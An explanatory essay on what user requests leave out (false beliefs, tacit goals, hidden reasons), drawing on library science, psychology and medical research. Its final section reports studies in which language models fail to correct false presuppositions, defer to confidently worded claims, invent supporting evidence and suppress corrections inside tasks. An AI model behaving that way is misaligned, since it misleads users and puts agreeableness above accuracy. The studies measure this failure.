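# Hidden reasons, false beliefs and tacit goals: what user requests leave out, and how to elicit preferences reliably

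## What can be missing from a request?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, showing examples, explaining options or watching what the person does. Librarians, support engineers and assistants built on language models all do it, usually starting from a request of a sentence or two. A request is weak evidence of what its author wants, because people may not be aware of their reasons for asking, may base the request on false beliefs, and have goals they do not mention.

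Suppose a woman asks an assistant for the cheapest good dehumidifier because one wall of her flat is damp. She believes the damp is condensation, but a pipe is leaking behind the plaster. She wants to sell the flat in spring, but hasn't mentioned this because her question was about dehumidifiers. The pipe belongs to her neighbour, and any talk of leaks would start a quarrel with him. She hasn't admitted to herself that she is avoiding that quarrel, and believing the damp is condensation helps her avoid it.

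Her *request* is what she literally asks for, a good, cheap dehumidifier. Her *preference* is a ranking of outcomes by how much she wants them, whether or not she has ever stated it. A *final goal* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something she wants only because she believes it will lead to a final goal. She wants the dehumidifier for the sake of a dry wall, the dry wall for the sake of the sale, and the sale for whatever she plans to do with the money. Each step depends on a belief about cause and effect. If one of these beliefs is wrong, she can get the dehumidifier she asked for without getting any closer to her final goal.

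Three gaps separate her request from her preference. Her *false belief* is about the condensation. Such a belief is a mistaken view of the world (in other cases, of the assistant) that makes the request look like a good way to reach her goal. Her *tacit goal* is the sale. People often leave such goals and constraints unsaid because they seem obvious. Her *hidden reason* is the wish to avoid a quarrel with the neighbour, a motive that helps produce the request and that she does not recognise or does not disclose. A fact may correct the belief and a question may bring out the sale, but she could answer every question honestly and still never mention the neighbour. The hidden reason also helps sustain the false belief, because wanting to avoid a quarrel gives her a reason not to look behind the plaster.

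### Who can see what

In 1955 the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham devised a two-by-two grid, the Johari window, for sorting what a person knows about herself and what others know about her. With an assistant in place of the others, the dehumidifier case looks like this:

| | The assistant has it in view | The assistant does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The user has it in view** | The request: a cheap, good dehumidifier | The tacit goal: selling in spring |
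| **The user does not** | What corrects the false belief: damp has other causes, leaks among them | The hidden reason: avoiding the neighbour |

The leak is in the bottom-left cell even though the assistant has never seen the wall and cannot know that this pipe leaks. The assistant can still know that pipes leak and that a dehumidifier does not mend them, which is enough to raise the possibility and let a plumber check. If the assistant never thinks of leaks either, the leak moves to the bottom-right cell. Similarly, if the woman had known her hidden reason and kept quiet about it, that reason would be in the top-right cell with the sale.

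Only the bottom-right cell holds *unknown unknowns* in the strict sense, which are considerations that matter to the request but that neither party has thought of. In the top-right and bottom-left cells, one party could raise the matter. Economists have a theory of this kind of unawareness. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) distinguishes a lack of information, where someone doesn't know which of several possibilities is true, from a lack of conception, where someone has never thought of the possibility. In one of its examples, the owner of a firm knows of a lawsuit that could cut the firm's value by $20 a share, and a buyer knows of an innovation that could add $20. Neither has thought of the other's item, and each knows that the other is unaware. The two items belong in the top-right and bottom-left cells, and a conversation could reveal both.

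Formally, write K(E) for "she knows E" and U(E) for "she is unaware of E". Being unaware of E implies that she does not know E and also does not know that she does not know it:

U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E)

A person may accept that there are things she has not thought of, but she can never know that she is unaware of a particular thing, so asking her to name it is useless.

Ordinary models of uncertainty, which list every possible state of the world and treat knowledge as ruling some of them out, have no room for this. Schipper gives a short proof, which he credits to Dekel and colleagues. Add three assumptions to the one above: whoever is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it; nobody ever knows that she is unaware of E; and everybody knows whatever is true in all states, the full set of which is S. Then

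U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

The first step uses the assumption that someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it. The next applies the definition of unawareness to U(E) itself. Nobody ever knows that she is unaware of E, so "she does not know that she is unaware of E" is true in every state and therefore equals S. Everybody knows S, so the set of states in which she does not know it is empty. In such a model, nobody is ever unaware of anything. The result matters for assistants because a natural design for one is a list of hypotheses about the user, each with a probability. That design can represent doubt about whether she is selling the flat, but it cannot raise the probability of a motive that is missing from the list, whatever she says.

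The term "unknown unknowns" is often used more loosely. i2Insights' *How can we know unknown unknowns?* also applies it to false convictions and denial, and suggests a rough test for telling denial from unawareness, which is whether the person is receptive once somebody points the matter out. If the woman rings a plumber after hearing "it could be a pipe", she just hadn't thought of it, but if she argues that it can't be the pipe, she is probably in denial for reasons to do with the neighbour.

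False beliefs also fit the grid poorly in another way. When Shenton (2007) applied it to library users and librarians in *Viewing information needs through a Johari Window*, he added a fifth class for needs that the individual misunderstands. The woman wrongly believes she knows the cause of the damp, so she has no reason to ask about it.

Neither party can tell from its own position exactly what the other knows or believes. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) models what a household robot should explain to the person it works with. The robot does not know what the person believes or which of its facts the person shares, so it has to rely on evidence of varying strength: what the person told it, what it knows the person perceived, and what the person agreed with earlier. A first request from a stranger provides almost none of this evidence.

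### Taylor's four levels of need

Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes four levels through which a need passes before it reaches a librarian as a question. The *visceral* need is real but unexpressed, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction, such as the woman's unease about her flat. The *conscious* need is a rambling description in her head that something is wrong with that wall and spring is coming. The *formalised* need is a rational, concrete statement, such as "what is making this wall damp, and how do I get it dry before viewings start?" The *compromised* need is the question recast to fit what she expects the system to deliver. She expects product recommendations, so she asks for a product. According to Taylor, a skilled librarian works back from the compromised question to the formalised one and, if possible, to the conscious one.

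Long (1989) gives an example of a compromised question in *Question Negotiation in the Archival Setting*. A researcher calls a university archive and asks about Professor Smith, who taught sociology there at the turn of the century. The archivist could provide biographical material and think the request had been met. But the researcher is studying relief work that Smith took part in after the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. He asked about Smith because he expected the archive to keep professors' papers, and he did not realize it also held records of the students' relief efforts. Compromise can also make a question too broad. Long describes people who want to know about one episode but ask for the history of a whole university administration, hoping that a large request will miss nothing.

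Years of using search engines have taught people to cut questions down to keywords, and they have carried the habit over to AI assistants. This leaves out much of what an assistant could have used. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) includes instructions for grading how well users understand what an assistant knows and can do, which give "stomach hurts sharp pain" as a sign that someone is treating the assistant like Google.

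Taylor also interviewed special librarians, mostly in technical organisations, for sixty to ninety minutes each, and drew out five things they tried to establish:

1. the subject of the inquiry;
2. the inquirer's objective and motivation;
3. the inquirer's personal background;
4. how the inquiry relates to the way the library organises its files;
5. what kind of answer the inquirer will accept.

Taylor thought motivation was probably the most critical, because people who cannot define what they want can often still say why they need it. One request for a directory address became a search on moulds, and a query about whether a certain place existed became a search for rat repellents. Asking why would probably reveal the woman's plan to sell. It would help less with the neighbour, and psychologists' experiments on self-knowledge give reason to doubt that people can always report their own motives.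 Sometimes the person at the desk is asking for someone else. Librarians told Taylor about researchers whom a vice president had sent down as messengers, and these researchers often did not know what the information was for.

Taylor drew the five categories from his interviews, but not the four levels, although readers often assume he did. In a note, he credits the levels to a 1961 paper by James Perry and to his own 1962 article. Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, points out that this part of Taylor's paper is not based on the research it reports. Yet Tyckoson (2015), introducing a reprint, says Taylor derived the levels from his interviews and from students' search logs. The mistake matters because the levels are the most cited part of the paper, making up 32 per cent of the concepts that later authors took from it, by a count Tyckoson quotes. They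 are useful as a framework but should not be cited as a measurement. The five categories also have a narrow base. In his full 1967 report, Taylor thanks eleven specialists by name, at places such as Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation, and Pikas notes that he explains neither how he chose them nor how he analysed what they said.

Halldorsson and Murfin, who studied questions that conceal the real need or rest on faulty information, cite an observational study in one academic library. A quarter of all questions there were indirect in some respect, and staff resolved 73 per cent of those. About one question in fifteen was therefore both indirect and unresolved, even with a trained person at the desk.

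*The Pneuma Project* (2026), a design for a system that helps people find data, distinguishes only two levels of information need. The *latent* need is what the task requires, and the *active* need is the user's current working hypothesis about it. Conversation is supposed to bring the active need closer to the latent one, which assumes that the latent need stays fixed. Taylor expected the visceral need itself to change as information came in, and his account fits better when people form their preferences during the conversation.

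### The XY problem

Programmers call one version of this the XY problem. As xyproblem.info explains it, a user wants to do X but does not know how. He thinks Y would achieve it, but does not know how to do Y either, so he asks about Y. The helpers struggle with the odd question and waste much time before they learn that he wants X and that Y was never a suitable way to do it. In the site's main example, someone asks how to print the last three characters of a filename when he wants the file extension, which is not always three letters long.

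Mark-Jason Dominus (1998) described the pattern in a newsgroup for the Perl programming language, and wished he had a name for it. His recurring example was someone who has a list of strings and asks how to check whether it contains a particular one. Usually the best answer is to replace the list with a hash, a structure made for lookups. But the person has not mentioned the larger task, so most helpers suggest clumsy ways of searching a list. Dominus liked to guess the task, but found guessing difficult, error-prone and socially risky. Even when he guessed right, onlookers could think he was being facetious, because the question was perfectly clear. An assistant runs the same risk if it answers a question about dehumidifiers with a remark about plumbing.

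The standard advice makes the person asking responsible for a clear request. Eric Raymond and Rick Moen's *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way* tells readers to describe the goal instead of the step they are stuck on, and to report symptoms instead of guesses. The first rule would have helped the woman, because a sensible helper who knew about the sale from the start would have asked about the wall. The second is harder to follow than it looks, because a false belief does not feel like a guess to the person who holds it. She would report "condensation on the wall" as a symptom in good faith.

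*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) observes that customers often voice needs as complaints or feature requests, which analysts then have to translate back into needs. Language models can help with that translation. The paper identifies no way for AI to help with needs that customers cannot put into words, and relies instead on watching how people work around problems with the products they have.

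### When a system acts on the request

Taylor distinguished commands from questions. In a command, the inquirer asks for a specific item, having already assumed it will meet their need, and the process ends when the item arrives. A question stays open and changes with what the search turns up. Taylor had about twenty undergraduates record their own searches. One wanted to know how a particular amplifier worked in a particular memory unit. When he ran out of sources, he changed his question to how such amplifiers work in general, which he could do because he was doing the search himself.

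A list of links keeps the woman in that position. She may open a page on telling condensation from a leak, or see that a machine takes two months to dry a room and start counting the weeks until spring. The links aren't chosen with her gaps in mind, but she reads them with everything she knows and can revise her question after each click.

A system that carries out long tasks on its own treats her request as a command. It might compare forty dehumidifiers, order one, track the humidity in the room and book a decorator for the week the readings come down. The dehumidifier does dry the air, so the readings may well come down, but the pipe keeps wetting the wall. Every step depends on the same mistake about the cause of the damp, and she sees none of the pages that might have corrected it. She also pays for the dehumidifier and the decorator, and loses part of the winter in which she could have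 had the pipe mended.

One remedy is for the system to ask before it starts. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' control over their own affairs, scores a clarifying question higher than a guess at the missing information, but deducts four points out of ten if the question misses the most critical unknown. The natural question about a dehumidifier is how large the room is, but the woman would answer correctly and the order would still go through. Asking whether the patch stays wet in warm, dry weather would be more likely to stop it.

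## Do people know why they want what they ask for?

The woman can find out whether the wall stays wet in dry weather by looking at it. Explaining why she wants a dehumidifier and not a plumber is harder, because she has to report on her own mind. She may not realise that she is avoiding her neighbour, and then she will sincerely give some other reason. Or she may know and prefer not to say. The assistant gets the same reply either way ("it's only condensation"). The difference matters because people sometimes share a reason they have been keeping back once they trust the listener or are asked the right question, but they can't share one they aren't aware of.

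### The stockings

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments. They guessed that people carry over the habit of shopping around and avoid choosing the first things they see.

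In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence later answers. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. Even they were probably guessing, because for some words far more students claimed an influence than the pairs could have influenced.

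People also named influences that had no detectable effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise did not detectably change their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had lowered at least one.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by recalling how they made it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. If this is right, a stranger with the same general knowledge should be able to explain the man's choices about as well as he can.

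The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they say they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would matter. And since the stockings were identical, no shopper could have reported a good reason for choosing one pair over another.

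Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three shoppers who all say they chose the brightest pair of stockings. Sylvia chose her pair because she believed it was the brightest, but it wasn't. Roberto chose his because it was on the right, and came up with brightness afterwards. Swati takes "why?" as a request to justify her choice, so she gives a reason that would justify choosing stockings. Bortolotti, like Nisbett and Wilson, thinks most of the real shoppers were like Roberto, but does not rule out the others. An assistant would need to treat them differently. Sylvia has a false belief, so showing her the stockings under a better lamp should change her choice. Roberto has a hidden reason, so under the same lamp he would probably just find something else to like about the right-hand pair.

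*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics about introspection, defends it by limiting what it is expected to reveal. The paper argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that people could be expected to observe only the process. A shopper might therefore report her deliberation accurately without knowing what influenced it. This may well succeed as a defence of introspection, but anyone relying on the shopper's answer also needs to know about those influences.

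### The swapped faces

Another limitation of the stockings experiment is that it can't prove any individual shopper's explanation wrong, because it shows that position influenced the group but not which shoppers it influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) avoided this problem with a card trick. Experimenters showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

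People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Even with unlimited time and faces that were not much alike, they noticed no more than 27 per cent. Including swaps they reported only in interviews afterwards, they noticed at most 26 per cent overall. People defended the faces they had rejected with as much confidence, detail and feeling as the faces they had chosen. Some praised features that only the wrong face had, which cannot have been their reasons for choosing. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*.

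They counted a swap as noticed only if the person gave some sign of it, but people can notice things without saying so. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore and got a similar result, with 16.9 per cent of swaps reported at the time. But when they asked afterwards about problems with the task, the share of people who had reported at least one swap rose from 37.5 to 75 per cent. Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later reports may be guesses. Still, seven of the twelve people who had reported a swap during the task let a later one pass without comment, even though they had good reason to watch for more.

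Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this silence in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They ran two experiments with 64 participants in all, one using colour photographs and the other black-and-white faces. Each person made 30 choices, and the computer showed the wrong picture after eight of them. A camera tracked pupil size, because pupils widen with surprise. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all the pairs in a new order.

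With the colour photographs, participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps aloud. They later identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not reported and wrongly marked only about 3 per cent of the other pairs, so they are very unlikely to have been guessing. All ten participants who had reported nothing could identify swaps afterwards, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Most of those who reported only some of the swaps thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps ("Huh? I did not choose that") but then gave reasons for choices they had not made.

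With faces, participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not reported at the time. This low figure overstates the evidence for choice blindness, because the memory test was much harder. Participants identified only 53 per cent of the swaps they had reported aloud, and wrongly marked about 9 per cent of the other pairs. If they remembered the swaps they noticed silently about as well as those they reported, they had noticed roughly half of the unreported swaps.

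Pupil widening is weaker evidence than the memory test. People's pupils widened after swaps whether or not they said anything, but this does not show that they were aware of the swap. An earlier team saw the same widening and attributed it to mental effort in people who had noticed nothing.

Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear how far this undermines the original card trick. A person at a computer can blame a slip of the finger, but a person who has just watched someone slide a photograph across a table can't explain the mismatch so easily. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that the interviews had ruled out people being afraid to speak up. When the interviewers described an experiment with secret swaps to the people who had shown no sign of noticing any, 84 per cent said that they would have noticed. This supports him, because somebody who had seen the swaps and kept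 quiet would more naturally have said "you did that to me". So some of the blindness was probably real, at least for strangers' faces, but 13 per cent is a poor estimate of how often people know what they chose.

People also make the opposite error. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through the wrong action. People may keep track of what their hand did as well as what they wanted.

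The most useful result for an assistant is that people readily let mistakes pass. Suppose the assistant reads back the woman's request as "a quiet dehumidifier for a bedroom", though she never mentioned noise or a bedroom. If she doesn't object, that is weak evidence that the summary was right. She may have missed the error, noticed it and assumed the assistant had its reasons, or decided that quiet would be nice after all, which is easy when a preference is still forming.

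### How well people report what mattered

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) directly tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim that a stranger could explain a choice as well as the chooser. Its five studies included 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to explain someone else's. Each chooser made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, described in a table of nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Choosers then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

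To check these ratings, the researchers needed a measure of what had mattered that did not depend on asking. They got it by fitting weights to the choices. The model gives each home a score *a* between 0 and 1 on each attribute, and gives the chooser a weight *w* between −1 and 1 for how strongly the attribute attracts or repels her. The value of home A is the weighted sum

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

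and the probability that she picks A over B depends on the difference in value:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

Here β stands for how consistently she follows her own values. Suppose two homes differ only in size and kitchen. A scores 0.8 on size and 0.2 on kitchen, and B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If she puts a weight of 0.75 on size and 0.20 on kitchen, she values A at 0.64 and B at 0.48. With β at 10, she picks A about 83 per cent of the time. If the two weights were reversed, she would pick A about 1 per cent of the time. A single choice of A is therefore strong evidence for the first set of weights over the second. The fitted weights are those that best account for all 100 choices.

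People also take short cuts, and leaving them out of the model would make the estimated weights wrong. Some people consider only one attribute, some treat every attribute they care about as equally important, and some look only at which home is better on an attribute, not by how much. Combining these short cuts gives six possible methods of choosing, including the full calculation with no short cuts. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person and averaged the resulting weights, giving more probable methods more influence. On simulated choosers with known weights, the procedure recovered those weights almost perfectly.

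For each person, they then correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes, and only three of them guessed 0.80 or higher.

Some people could score a perfect correlation just by naming one attribute, because they had used only one. This was true of about half the people in the home studies and 15 per cent of those choosing films. Without them, the average correlations fall only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

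People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35 and 36 per cent of participants in the home studies, and 47 per cent with films, correctly reported which short cuts they had and had not used. About 17 per cent would have been right by chance. So a user who says price mattered most to her is probably right, but her account of how she traded price against everything else is less reliable.

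People can report their preferences accurately without looking inward. A person might watch herself choose the larger home again and again and infer that she cares about size, just as a stranger could. To test this explanation, Morris and colleagues had each observer go through all 100 choices of one chooser, click the same buttons, and then report that person's weights. Observers received a bonus for accuracy, which the choosers had not. Choosers still did better, so Nisbett and Wilson's prediction was wrong for choices like these. The choosers' average correlation was 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32.

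Choosers may have drawn on private knowledge rather than introspection, such as a memory of hating life in a small flat. The researchers found no sign of this. Choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking films were no more accurate than others, and observers did no better when they resembled their chooser demographically. The researchers accept that this does not settle the matter, but the implication for an assistant is the same either way. An assistant that infers preferences from clicks and purchases is in the observer's position, usually with far messier data, and on this evidence it would do better to ask users as well.

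It would not know which users to believe, though. People's accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Their method of choosing, how well the model fitted them and how well they understood the questions together explained at most about a quarter of the variation. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured reliably predicted the rest. Those included people's questionnaire ratings of their own insight, so asking the woman whether she knows herself well would not help.

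### What nobody put on the list

The two experiments asked about different things, so these findings may not contradict the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues asked people about nine attributes printed in front of them, while Nisbett and Wilson asked about position, an influence that no shopper would think of listing. The later design could not have picked up that influence. Morris and colleagues randomised which home appeared on which side and excluded anyone who had chosen the same side on more than 80 per cent of trials. Both are sensible precautions against careless clicking, but the exclusion might also have dropped people who were swayed by position as strongly as the stocking shoppers were.

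The conditions also favoured self-knowledge. The instructions told choosers at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the table listed everything they were supposed to weigh. Real choices rarely come with such a table, and Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes presented less explicitly. The stockings were the opposite extreme, because they were identical and only irrelevant influences could decide between them.

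Both sets of results can therefore be true. People can often say fairly accurately how they weighed the things they were considering, yet be unaware of something else that influenced them. If the assistant asks the woman to rate price, noise and running costs, it has good reason to believe her ratings, but not to assume that the list is complete. No shop lists "does not involve the neighbour" as a feature of a dehumidifier, and she would not think to add it.

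The assistant could add it by asking whether it matters to her that the repair stays inside her own flat. Once somebody names a consideration, she may be able to weigh it as well as any other. But Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to choices that involve other people, where someone may have a motive for not knowing or not admitting what sways her.

### What patients do not tell their doctors

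Finding out what people knowingly leave unsaid requires a different kind of study, in which researchers ask people for their reasons before the conversation where they omit them. *Patients' unvoiced agendas in general practice consultations* (Barry, Bradley and colleagues, 2000) studied 35 patients of 20 family doctors in England. The researchers interviewed the patients about their symptoms, worries and hopes before the appointment, recorded the consultation, and interviewed the doctor the next day and the patient a week later.

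Only four of the 35 patients raised with the doctor everything they had told the researchers beforehand. Most had five or more items on their minds. Of the 33 who had symptoms, 24 told the doctor about all of them. Patients more often left out their own ideas about what was wrong, their fears about the future, side effects, their circumstances at home, and that they did not want a prescription.

One mother brought in her three-year-old, who had a cough. She had told the researchers that she wanted to hear there was no infection and that she was not keen on antibiotics, but she told the doctor neither. He assumed she had come for antibiotics and prescribed them. He later said he had realised from her body language that he had misunderstood her, and that he need not have prescribed. But she had taken the prescription straight to a pharmacist, and she gave her daughter the whole course, believing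 that a doctor who prescribed antibiotics must have found something serious.

A lorry driver with stomach trouble and stress was far more open, and told his doctor about his weight, his sex life and his fear of a heart attack. But he did not say that he wanted to avoid antidepressants, which had once made him sluggish. The doctor prescribed sleeping tablets, which the man mistook for antidepressants. He never collected them, and did not come back as the doctor had asked.

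Fourteen of the 35 consultations ended in problems of this kind, and in all fourteen Barry and colleagues traced at least one problem to something the patient had not said. The count alone doesn't show that omissions cause problems, because 31 patients left something out, including at least 17 of the 21 whose consultations had no such problems. Leaving something out is normal and usually does no great harm. The case for a causal link rests on the individual stories, where the link is often easy to follow.

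The researchers did not ask patients why they had kept things back, and some items may have stopped mattering during the consultation. Barry and colleagues suggest that patients worry about wasting the doctor's time and what is appropriate to mention. Later work fits this explanation. *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of research on recorded consultations, describes the standard appointment as organised around a single chief problem, although patients often bring several. In *Nurse practitioner consultations in primary health care*, a patient recalls feeling "a bit guilty" about raising a second problem, then finding that the nurse did not mind.

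Some of these pressures should be weaker with an assistant, because no one else is waiting for a turn, but others may remain. Patients tended to mention symptoms, which they thought were what doctors deal with, much as Taylor's library users adjusted their questions to fit what they expected the library to hold. A user who thinks of an assistant as a way to find products may leave out her family and her fears without feeling that she is hiding anything.

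It is hard to tell from the conversation alone that anything is missing. Under an earlier study's criteria for simple and complex consultations, 15 of the 35 would have counted as simple. Once Barry and colleagues took the interviews into account, only three did. The other twelve patients had concerns that never came up in the consultation, such as not wanting the prescription they were about to receive. They had readily told the researchers about these concerns, but the researchers had asked a question that doctors seldom ask: "Is there anything you don't want the doctor to do for you?"

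## How often do requests rest on false beliefs, and do assistants correct them?

A good question can bring out what a person has left unsaid, but people don't recognize their own false beliefs, so somebody else has to notice them. An assistant is most likely to notice a false belief when it shows in the wording of the request. Suppose a leaking pipe has made a wall damp, and the user asks, "How do I get rid of the condensation on my wall?" The question takes for granted that the damp is condensation. Linguists call a statement that a question or instruction takes for granted a *presupposition*, and this one is false. "Which dehumidifier is cheapest?" may come from the same mistaken belief but doesn't presuppose it. Researchers have mostly studied false presuppositions, so their figures leave out requests like the second one.

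### How common false presuppositions are

The best recent estimate comes from Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. They sampled messages ending in a question mark from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and labelled 100 questions by hand. About 13 per cent had a false presupposition. With so few questions, the standard error is

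√(0.13 × 0.87 / 100) ≈ 0.034

which gives a margin of error of 6.6 percentage points either way, or a range of roughly 6 to 20 per cent. The labels add more uncertainty. A second person labelled every question and agreed with the first on 85 per cent of them, so the two disagreed about more questions than the 13 or so in the final count.

Figures were higher in older collections of naturally occurring questions, at 21 per cent in a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues and 25 per cent in CREPE, which is drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". People go to that forum with things that puzzle them, and they are often puzzled because they believe something false.

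Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, used the same WildChat data but reached a far lower estimate, that only one conversation in 500 is relevant to misinformation. They were looking for claims that are false, widely shared and potentially harmful, such as the idea that vaccines alter human DNA. Wang and colleagues would count a wrong date in a history question, but Guo, Xu and Ritter would not. They would also exclude the woman's mistake about her wall, since nobody else shares it.

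The 13 per cent figure may be too low for false beliefs in general. Wang and colleagues excluded instructions, as well as any questions they could not judge without specialist knowledge. They expect higher rates in fields such as medicine and law, where lay people know less.

### Answering well and still leaving the mistake

A model that answers questions well may still fail to correct the false beliefs in them. For *Cancer-Myth* (2025), Zhu, Chen and colleagues first asked three cancer doctors to rate answers to 25 real patient questions without knowing who had written them. GPT-4-Turbo scored 4.13 out of 5, and licensed medical social workers scored 3.20. However, the doctors noticed that the models often did not correct patients' misunderstandings. One person wrote that their 70-year-old mother had advanced lymphoma and that her companions had told her she would get no treatment, and asked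 what to expect. The model described palliative care, although even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable.

Zhu and colleagues then built a harder test. They collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models write patient questions based on them. Each model answered the questions it had written, and the researchers kept the questions whose answers failed to address the myth. Doctors checked a selection of these and approved 585. A model got credit only for fully correcting the mistake. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the first models tested, did so 27 per cent of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo did so 15 per cent of the time, despite its good marks from the doctors. A system in which several models played doctors discussing the case scored 2 per cent.

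In the 2026 version of the paper, which includes GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, Zhu and colleagues report that no model exceeded 43 per cent. Wang and colleagues later put 100 of the questions to Gemini 3 Flash without special instructions, and it gave a full correction for 29 per cent. These figures don't measure how often patients are misled in practice, because the set consists of questions that a model had already got wrong.

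Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, avoided this selection by starting from about 13,000 true and false claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five increasingly firm requests. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, the mildest request is to verify it, and the firmest is to compile a comprehensive report confirming it.

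Models that reasoned at length before answering were 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate overall than the same models with reasoning off or at a minimum, but they still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims. Those averages include the mildest requests, which take nothing for granted. Without those requests, the range is about 29 to 47 per cent, and for the firmest requests it is 37 to 70 per cent.

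Some of these failures come from gaps in the model's knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 16 per cent of false claims even when the user only asked whether they were true. With the firmest wording, it failed on 41 per cent, and the extra 25 points come from the way the user asked. Firm wording also raised the model's agreement with true claims from 80 to 91 per cent, so its answers depended partly on how confident the user sounded.

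Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two smaller models supported a false claim. In 57 per cent of them, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. It usually then made a small factual error while gathering support, built on the error, and ended with a confident answer. About 12 per cent of the responses contained invented evidence, almost always because the user had asked for an article or report.

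### When the false claim comes inside a task

The woman might write, "Three dehumidifiers for a bedroom wall with condensation. Prices only, no explanations." Her false belief is now incidental to a small task, and she has asked the assistant not to comment. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested requests like this.

In one study, a language model wrote 300 short instructions, each containing a false claim, and researchers reviewed them by hand. One was a request for the main features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, but the car launched in 2012. The researchers gave eight models each instruction alone and then with three kinds of additions: background about the user ("I'm a grad student"), requirements for format or length, and a limit on the scope of the answer ("no disclaimers needed").

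Alone, the models corrected between 80 and 99 per cent of the claims. Chen and colleagues then measured how often the additions put a stop to this:

suppression rate = claims corrected alone but accepted inside a task / claims corrected alone

GPT-5.1 corrected 289 false claims when they were presented alone, but accepted 259 of them when they appeared inside a task, a suppression rate of 90 per cent. Four of the eight models had rates above 80 per cent, and Qwen3.5-Plus had the lowest, at 19 per cent.

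These rates are easy to misread. The appendix explains that each claim appeared in up to ten different tasks, and that accepting it in any one of them counted as suppression. A model could correct the claim nine times out of ten and still be counted as failing. In a separate experiment, which appears to count one response per claim, the researchers combined all the additions in a single request. The failure rates were much lower:

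| Model | Corrected alone | Accepted in at least one of up to ten tasks* | Accepted in a single combined task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 90% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94% | 84% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 83% | 58% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92% | 81% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 31% | 4% |

*As a share of the claims the model corrected alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show how much repetition can matter. A model with a 4 per cent chance of accepting a claim on each attempt has about a 34 per cent chance of accepting it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.96¹⁰), close to the recorded 31 per cent. The single-task figures are a better guide to what happens when somebody asks once, and they are still high for four of these models, at 30 to 60 per cent.

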